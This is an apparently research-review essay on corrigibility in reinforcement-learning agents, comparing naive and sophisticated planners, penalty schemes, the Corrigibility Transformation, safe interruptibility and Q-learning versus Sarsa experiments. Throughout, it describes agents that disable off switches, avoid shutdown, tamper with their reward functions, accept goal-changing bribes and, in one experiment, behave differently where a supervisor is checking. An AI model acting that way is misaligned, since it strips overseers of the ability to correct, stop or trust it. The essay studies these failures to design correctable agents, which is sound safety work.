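The naive planner is vulnerable because it is exactly indifferent between keeping its reward function and losing it, so the smallest additional reward determines its choice. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a forum post, raises a similar concern about methods that make an agent indifferent to changes in its utility function, calling them fragile "knife-edge" solutions. For the same reason, a naive planner will miss a correction its designers want it to receive if doing so saves a single step.

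Critics of naive planners have concluded from the bribe argument that such agents are extremely unsafe. Everitt and Hutter instead think the choice between naive and sophisticated planning depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Suppose an uncorrected mistake in the reward function and an accidental change to it would each do the designers 100 units of harm. If there is a 20% chance that the function needs correcting and a 5% chance of an accident that foresight would prevent, the expected harm is 5 units with a naive planner and 20 with a sophisticated planner that blocks every correction. If the two probabilities are swapped, the sophisticated planner does less harm.

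Bribes fit this calculation less well because their probability is not fixed. Once people know that an agent will accept any reward function for a small payment, those who could profit from it will make offers. The critics are therefore right about naive planners that strangers can reach and pay. Their argument is much weaker in a laboratory where only the designers can change the reward function, and a sophisticated planner with a mistaken goal may be the greater danger there.

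*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. The naive planner has much the same weakness as a submissive agent, because it lets anyone change its goals. According to the paper, building an agent that defers to legitimate authority but resists misuse is an unsolved problem.

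### Why not resisting is not enough

Everitt and Hutter's 2019 version lists three properties that a corrigible agent should have:

- **Tolerance:** it does not interfere with corrections.
- **Maintenance:** it preserves people's ability to correct it.
- **Temperance:** it avoids steps that would be hard to reverse after a correction, such as building other agents that resist correction.

The naive planner is only weakly corrigible. Such an agent might start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even though it could predict that its users will later want the process stopped.

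Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. The agent can make one diamond per step by hand or start an unstoppable machine that makes two per step. Its current reward function gives +1 for each new diamond. After ten steps, the users will have enough diamonds and will change the reward for each further diamond to −1.

| Judged by | Machine | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | 200 | 100 |
| Sophisticated planner | 200 | 10 |
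| Users | 20 − 180 = −160 | 10 |

The naive planner starts the machine because it ignores the coming change. The sophisticated planner has an even stronger reason to start it. It predicts that its later self would stop making diamonds by hand after ten steps, so it uses the machine as a precommitment. If using the machine reduced the total by 150, the naive planner would work by hand, because it would expect 100 that way and only 50 from the machine. The sophisticated planner would still start the machine, because it would expect only 10 from working by hand.

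The naive planner also has no reason to maintain the channel through which corrections arrive. If a robot receives its updates by radio, it won't repair a broken aerial, and it will trade a working one for a diamond. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar loss in systems that modify themselves, which may use up their capacity to learn from corrections without intending to resist them. It suggests a "plasticity reserve" as a remedy, a part of the system's adaptable capacity that ordinary optimization cannot use.

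*Corrigibility*, an online reference article, describes a stronger form of corrigibility in which an AI would rebuild its shutdown button if something destroyed it. The article leaves this behavior out of its basic definition because people may prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown.

### Penalties

The simplest protection against accidents is to penalize the agent for stepping on the parameter tiles. This works on a naive planner because its current reward function scores the whole plan, including the step onto the tile. Crossing the tile gained 1 in the example above, so a penalty of 2 makes the agent go around it.

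But an agent facing a penalty of 2 will still accept a bribe worth slightly more than 2. Designers must also list every change they want to prevent. Everitt and colleagues note that it may be hard to write a penalty that allows useful self-modifications and no others. If the penalty covers all changes, even a naive planner will avoid corrections.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, illustrates the problem using the example of an agent whose route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If the designers penalize the agent for refusing requests, it detours to press a button that blocks requests. If they reward it for accepting requests, it triggers them on purpose. Also penalizing it for pressing the button would work here, but not if the designers had overlooked another way to block requests and the agent found it.

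More general penalties don't require such a list. Attainable utility preservation penalizes actions that greatly change the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. It would probably penalize the unstoppable diamond machine, because the machine would make any goal that required fewer diamonds harder to achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting the penalty's strength while the agent operates, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. But a general penalty can also discourage useful work that has large effects.

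### Treating some changes differently

Designers can make an agent naive about changes to one component of its reward and sophisticated about changes to another, as Everitt and Hutter suggested in 2019. The agent might ignore the effect of its users' updates on its later choices but anticipate the effect of the parameter tiles. In the two-step example, it would value the short path at 10 if its users controlled the switch and at 0 if the switch was a fault. It would then accept the correction but give up as much as 10 in reward to avoid the fault.

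*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent with a fixed "container" reward function. The container holds a "payload" function that people can replace through an input terminal. A balancing term keeps the agent's expected total reward the same whatever people enter. The agent therefore protects the container but is indifferent to changes in the payload.

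*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that builds petrol and electric cars and uses one reward function before a button press and another after it. The agent accepts the change that the button causes but still has an incentive to protect both functions from other changes, including by blocking physical processes that might corrupt them.

Both designs have to specify in advance which changes are legitimate. Anyone who takes over the legitimate channel can change the agent's goals without resistance. A mistake in the protected part is also hard to fix, because the agent will defend it.

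*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a more recent way to treat the two kinds of change differently:

1. Let the agent refuse any update from a designated channel at no cost.
2. For each action, estimate the total reward it would bring under the original goal if the agent refused all such updates.
3. Give the agent that estimate as an immediate reward for the action, even if it accepts updates, and add a small bonus for accepting.

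The agent cares only about this immediate reward, which is

$$R_C = Q(\text{state}, \text{action}, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot [\text{the agent accepts updates}]$$

where $Q$ is the estimate from step 2, $\delta$ is the bonus, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise.

In the two-step example, suppose the switch on the short path is a designated channel. The transformed agent then has the right to refuse the update, so the short path is worth 10, compared with 9 for the original detour. The agent takes the short path and accepts the update to collect the bonus. If the switch is not a designated channel, the agent can't refuse the change, so the short path is worth 0 and the agent takes the detour.

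Hudson tested this in a gridworld with two kinds of shutdown tile, one designated and one not, and a button to disable each. The transformed agent usually disabled only the undesignated tile, as Hudson intended. Agents with standard training, with extra rewards for updates, or with a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did. Prompts based on the transformation also sharply reduced language models' attempts to avoid shutdown.

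The method does not remove every risk. Unless blocking the designated channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, the agent has no reason not to block it. The agent may still disable the channel as a side effect of other work, or do serious damage before anyone sends an update. An extended version penalizes the agent for creating other agents that are not corrigible, but it assumes that the designers know which actions create them.

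A reader commenting on *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the proposal, points out that the agent must first learn what its actions are worth when it refuses updates, which may only be feasible in a simulation.

*MONA* (2025) also gives the agent only immediate rewards, but part of each reward is an overseer's approval of where the action is likely to lead. The agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it has no reason to protect its reward function from future changes, but it does have an incentive to mislead the overseer. Its response to a bribe depends on whether the overseer recognizes the offer and disapproves.

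### Learning the intended reward function

An agent can also treat updates as evidence about one fixed reward function its users have in mind. It then has a reason to visit them early, keep the channel for updates open and put off irreversible steps until it knows more. Everitt and Hutter therefore credit this design with maintenance and temperance, if the agent interprets the evidence correctly.

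The agent must also be unable to bias what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal brings a reward of 10 and the doctor goal a reward of 1. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

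Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ has the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where each $\mu$ is a way the world might be. The agent's actions can reveal which world it is in, but not change which reward function is right in that world. The child's learning process meets this condition if the parents always agree.

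An agent can make its reward easier to earn even if it cannot change the probability of each reward function. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite reward function. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is still 1/2, but it will now be rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

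An uninfluenceable process can still go wrong if the designers misjudge how the evidence relates to the intended function. One of Everitt and Hutter's gridworlds contains an expert, who gives the correct values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and a fool, who gives +1 for both. An agent that trusts them equally may average their answers and value rocks at 0. It may then become confident in the wrong function and ignore later corrections. Skade makes a similar point in an online discussion, arguing that if the learned goal stops matching what people want, the agent will not want them to correct it. The agent may also seek information in harmful ways, such as by interrogating its user.

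Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that uses the feedback it would have received if it had followed a safe policy. If that policy keeps the agent in the half of the board where only the expert is present, the fool's answers don't count. The designers no longer need to specify how reliable each source is, but the agent needs an accurate model of what would have happened. It may also ignore a real correction if its users would not have made it under the safe policy.

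To keep such mistakes correctable, Everitt and Hutter suggest combining this kind of learning with naivety about changes to the learning process. The agent plans ahead for what it may learn, but does not resist if its designers change how it learns. If the learning causes problems, the designers can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary naive planner.

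This combination addresses the diamond machine, because the agent can consider that its users may later want fewer diamonds. But the agent would still accept any new learning process for a small bribe, because it ignores how that process would affect its later choices. It also has no reason to maintain the channel through which its designers can replace its learning process. This kind of learning can also require a lot of computation.

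### Rewarding correctability

Designers can instead reward an agent directly for remaining correctable. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. In the one-step version, the reward for the switch is

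$$U_2 = -\left|p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}\right|$$

where the two probabilities are the agent's estimates, before and after it acts, that the switch works. This gives the agent a reason not to damage a working switch, which a naive planner lacks. But repairing a broken switch would raise the probability from 0 to 1 and incur the full penalty, so the formula discourages repairs.

These rewards also offer limited protection if an attacker can alter the agent. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, although it is possible to check whether it will do so within a limited period.

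Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and propose that the agent's overriding goal should be to remain correctable by designated people. Such an agent would have a reason to repair its correction channel and to refuse a stranger's bribe. However, its behaviour would depend heavily on who those people are. Hudson warns that corrigibility also lets people replace a socially beneficial goal with one that serves private interests, so society may need rules about who can use the designated channels and for what.

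## Which learning methods produce which planner?

The planners described so far work out their actions from a model of the world. Many RL agents have no such model and instead learn from experience how much reward each action tends to bring. An action's value depends on the actions that follow it, so these agents still need an assumption about what they will do next. Learning algorithms differ in this assumption, and some lead to naive behaviour and others to sophisticated behaviour.

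### Two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms of this kind. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Q-learning then updates the table by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

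where $\alpha$ determines how far one experience moves the estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Sarsa uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

Q-learning takes the highest value in the next state, whatever the agent does there. In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

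The two rules agree if the agent's next action is the best one according to the table, but not if the agent tries something at random, an operator takes over, or the agent has acquired a new reward function.

In the earlier two-step example, the short path changes the agent's reward function from Θ, which gives 10 for task A, to Θ′, under which the agent does task B. The detour keeps Θ but reduces the reward by 1. Suppose an agent repeats this example many times, always starting with Θ, and keeps a table that scores every outcome using Θ. After the short path, it usually does B, which is worth 0 under Θ, but it occasionally tries A.

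Q-learning uses the value of A, the best action according to Θ, so it values the short path at 10 and the detour at 9. It takes the short path, like the naive planner. Sarsa mostly uses the value of B, so it values the short path at close to 0 and the detour at about 9. It takes the detour, like the sophisticated planner. Everitt and Hutter suggest the same connection in their 2021 revision, but say only that these algorithms "may be" naturally naive or sophisticated.

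### Where the comparison is loose

Ordinary versions of both algorithms learn from the reward they observe, not the reward Θ would have given. After the short path, the agent does B and observes a reward of 10 from Θ′, so both algorithms learn to value the agent's options as the standard RL agent does. To get a naive or sophisticated planner, a designer must also rescore past experience with the current reward function.

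Sarsa also has to experience the change in reward function, probably many times, to learn how the agent acts afterward. A sophisticated planner with a good model can foresee a change that has never happened before. If a manufacturer updates a robot's goals only once, Sarsa has no earlier updates to learn from.

Sarsa's values also reflect the effects of the agent's random exploratory actions. A Sarsa agent that takes a random action one time in ten will avoid places where a random step does damage, even if its reward function never changes.

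### Learning under interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents whose operators sometimes take over. In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The designers still want the robot to go out, but if it treats the shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

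In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption signal makes the agent temporarily follow a different policy but doesn't change its reward function. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

An example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 shows the difference between the algorithms. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, the agent could collect another 1, but with a probability of at least 1/2 an operator forces it to take an action worth 0.

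| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Move on, without interruptions | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 |
| Move on, with interruptions | at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 |
| Always stay | 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8 |

Q-learning assigns a value of 2 to moving on, so the agent moves on and accepts the interruptions. Sarsa assigns it a value of at most 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

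Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that a slightly modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible. Its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different one. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the operator cannot interrupt with certainty from the start, although the probability of interruption can approach 1 as the agent learns.

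They also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealized agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Greater ability therefore does not automatically make an agent resist interruption. Everitt and Hutter took the idea for their naive planner from this work, replacing the interruption with a change of reward function.

However, an agent that ignores interruptions cannot prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should accept the shutdown but also arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. They think this behavior may require a completely different solution.

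### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalized the interruption model. They add one element to the usual description of an RL problem, a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in state $s$ if its policy is $\pi$. Without modification, this is just the probability that $\pi$ gives to $a$. The function can also represent an operator's override, a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

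The comparison covered four algorithms: Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy. There are two versions of Sarsa because its update uses the agent's next action, which is ambiguous when someone may change that action. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent performs, while virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, uses one drawn from the agent's own policy. The evolution strategy tries variations of the whole policy and moves towards those that earn more reward.

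Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified any actions, as long as the agent keeps trying every action. Empirical Sarsa takes later modifications into account but ignores modification of the present action. Direct maximization of total reward, which the evolution strategy approximates, takes both present and later modifications into account.

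Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In one counterexample, an agent can stop for a reward of 2, or take a reward of 1 and choose again. If its policy is to continue with certainty, a third action with a reward of −2 replaces its choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth at least 2.8 if there is any chance that the agent will later stop, so it should always continue. But if it always continues, continuing is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it should stop. This problem can arise because whether the action is replaced depends on the policy's exact probabilities. In the finite games among selves discussed earlier, each later self picks an action, and backward induction always finds a solution.

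*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, attributes the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy and on-policy learning. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another, while an on-policy algorithm learns about the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ignores modifications. Whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on which next action it uses in its update.

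### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two environments adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, an operator may stop the agent in a corridor on its way to a goal. The agent can prevent this by first taking a longer route to press a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time.

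| Algorithm | Later modifications | Modification of the present action | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores | Ignores | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores | Ignores | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Accounts for | Ignores | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Accounts for | Accounts for | Yes | No |

Each algorithm ended with the same behaviour every time it was trained, over at least ten runs. No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both environments. The off switch is like a correction and the whisky is like an accident, so this result matches the trade-off between naive and sophisticated planning described in the previous section.

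A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording some modifications differently. If the designer records the action the Q-learning agent chose while drunk, rather than the random one it performed, the agent treats its stumbling as a property of the world. It then learns to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. This works only if the modification depends on nothing but the action the policy chose in the current state.

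A third environment separates empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy. The agent chooses between a practice task and a real task, though 10% of the time it gets the other one. Both tasks contain a flaw that the agent can exploit to raise its reward, from 0 to 1 in the practice task and from 2 to 3 in the real task. Before the real task, a supervisor checks whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in the practice task. If so, the supervisor stops the agent, which then gets −3.

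Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and each algorithm learned the same policy every time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. By the rules of the environment, this policy earns an average of −2.6 per episode, compared with 1.8 for honest work on the real task.

Empirical Sarsa learned that the supervisor would stop it in the real task, so it chose the practice task and exploited the flaw there, earning an average of 0.6. It predicted the supervisor's response but did not change the behaviour that caused it. The evolution strategy earned the most, 2.7, by behaving differently where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

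In a final test, the agent made a single choice among rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever actions the agent's policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the reward of 1 and earned −0.46 on average, less than the 0 that random choice would have earned. The evolution strategy learned to favour the reward of −1 and earned 0.55. Empirical Sarsa did no better than Q-learning because the test had no later step for it to take into account.

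### Planning with a learned reward model

Many agents that plan with a model of the world also learn a model of their rewards. They record the rewards they observe in various situations and use these records to predict the rewards of imagined futures. Everitt and Hutter warn that these agents can behave very differently from current-reward-function optimizers, although both score imagined states with something they have now.

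The current reward function gives no extra reward for tampering, because it scores the resulting states in the usual way. But a learned model predicts what the agent will observe, including its reward. If a gridworld agent accidentally walks over the parameter tiles a few times and then receives more reward, an accurate model will predict more reward after the next visit. The agent may then visit the tiles on purpose.

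In the two-step example, suppose an agent has once installed the function that gives 20 for either task. It would predict the same high reward from installing the function again, so it would install it, as the standard RL agent does. Better learning makes the problem worse, since only a poor model would miss the connection between the tiles and the reward. An agent that has never seen tampered rewards may behave well until it first tampers by accident. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider it safest to let the agent query the current reward function directly.

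In online reward modelling, the agent's current reward function is a model trained on people's feedback, so the agent can score its plans by querying the latest version of that model. Whether the agent plans naively or with sophistication then affects how it treats the people who offer feedback.

Everitt and Hutter's 2019 version describes a gridworld in which an expert and a fool chase the agent to give it their opinions. A naive planner doesn't run from either, but a sophisticated planner runs from both because either might change its reward function. Once one of them catches the sophisticated planner, it avoids only the other.

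### Algorithms that look for sophisticated policies

Sarsa produces sophisticated planning as a by-product of its update rule. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) instead presents algorithms designed to search directly for an equilibrium among the selves.

A common method in RL, policy iteration, evaluates a policy, improves some of its actions and repeats. If the agent's valuations never change, improving a later action also helps every earlier self, so the policy gets steadily better. If the selves disagree, an improvement for a later self can harm an earlier one, and this guarantee fails. Lesmana and Pun's alternative, backward policy iteration, works as follows:

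1. Start with any policy.
2. Go through the time steps from last to first. At each step, evaluate every action by that self's own valuation, given the choices already updated for later steps.
3. Replace the policy's action only if another is strictly better.
4. Repeat the whole pass until a pass changes nothing.

The paper proves that this procedure ends after finitely many passes if there are finitely many states and actions, and that the final policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At the latest time step where a pass changes the policy, the new policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, by that step's own valuation. The procedure therefore never returns to a policy it has left, and it must end because there are only finitely many policies.

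If step 3 always picks the best available action, the first pass finds an equilibrium and the second only confirms it. The procedure is then ordinary backward induction. The versions that are useful in practice estimate action values from sampled experience. Lesmana and Pun modelled these on Q-learning and on actor-critic methods, which train one component to choose actions and another to evaluate them.

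Lesmana and Pun tested the actor-critic version on an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. The investor wants high expected wealth at the end of the year but dislikes variance:

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}_t[X_T] - \frac{1.2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_t(X_T)$$

where $X_T$ is final wealth. This goal is time-inconsistent because each self measures variance around its own expectation, which shifts as the investor gains or loses money.

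The simulated year had 100 trading steps. The safe asset returned 2%, and the risky one had a volatility of 30% and an average return of either 20% or −20%. The learned policy reached the known equilibrium after about 2,000 of 5,000 training episodes. It earned an average of about 35% in the rising market, with a standard deviation of 50%. In the falling market, it profited by betting against the risky asset and earned an average of about 45%, with a standard deviation of 60%.

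This test was easy because Lesmana and Pun gave the algorithm the form of the solution, leaving out only the average return and volatility of the risky asset, and started its value estimates close to the correct ones. They did not run a naive investor for comparison. They discuss policies that take the first action of each self's favourite plan, as a naive planner does, but set them aside because such policies generally lack theoretical guarantees.

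Valuations in the framework can depend on the agent's current state, so if that state includes the reward parameter, the framework should also cover an agent that can change its own reward function. However, the portfolio test does not involve such a change.

Research on these algorithms has continued in 2026, mainly in control theory. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) and *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) study policy iteration for a modified problem that rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. The second covers problems without a last step. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) considers agents that learn in continuous time and describes earlier progress in that setting as very limited.

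A learning algorithm can also produce a resolute planner. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) train agents with hyperbolic and other discount functions to maximize total reward as the first self values it. Their agent tracks the time step and the rewards it has collected, so it can still judge its options as the first self would. Skalse and Abate showed that a resolute planner's best action can depend on the time step. On Atari games, this agent outperformed an earlier hyperbolic agent that used the same policy at every step.

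### What would show how a language model plans?

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa do not carry over directly to language models, because developers usually fine-tune these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. Langlois and Everitt included one such method, REINFORCE, in their single-choice test. Unlike any of the other algorithms, it chose the rewards of 1 and 0 about equally often and earned −0.54. They left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

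Training may not favour either naive or sophisticated planning. If a model's goals never change during a training episode, both kinds of planning lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. If its goals change and the reward at each stage depends on the goal at that stage, training favours the standard RL agent. If training favours neither kind of planning, a model's response to an announced change of goal would depend on how it generalizes from other situations.

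Tests of whether language models avoid shutdown, such as Hudson's, do not distinguish naive planners from sophisticated ones. A naive planner may also avoid shutdown, because it would achieve less of its current goal if it were shut down. Refusing a new goal does not distinguish them either, since a model might have learned to object to such changes for their own sake.

In a better experiment, the experimenters would tell the model about a goal change that it cannot prevent. Suppose the model's current goal is to complete type A tasks, and it is told that after the first stage its goal will be to complete type B tasks. In the first stage, it can complete four A tasks, build a tool that would let it complete ten A tasks in the second stage, or build a tool that would let it complete ten B tasks in the second stage.

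| Announcement | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner | Standard RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Builds the A tool | Builds the A tool | Builds the A tool |
| Goal will change to B | Builds the A tool | Completes four A tasks | Builds the B tool |

The experimenter could also announce a probability $p$ that the goal will change, and vary the number of A tasks available immediately. A sophisticated planner would build the A tool only if that number were below $10(1-p)$. With $p = 0.5$, it would switch to immediate work at five tasks, while a naive planner would switch at ten regardless of the probability. A switching point between five and ten would suggest partial naivety.

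The experiment would have to continue into the second stage. If the model kept doing A tasks after its goal had supposedly changed, building the A tool would have reflected a correct prediction, not naivety. The experimenter should also ask the model beforehand which tasks it expects to do in the second stage. A model that builds the A tool and then does B tasks had a false belief if it predicted A tasks, and was pursuing a hypothetical objective if it predicted B tasks.

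Building the B tool would be harder to interpret, because a standard RL agent would do this, but so would a model that takes the announcement as evidence of what its user has always wanted. To tell them apart, the experimenter could state that the user still wants A tasks and that the change to B is a mistake nobody can stop. A model that serves the user's wishes should then complete the four A tasks, while a standard RL agent should still build the B tool.
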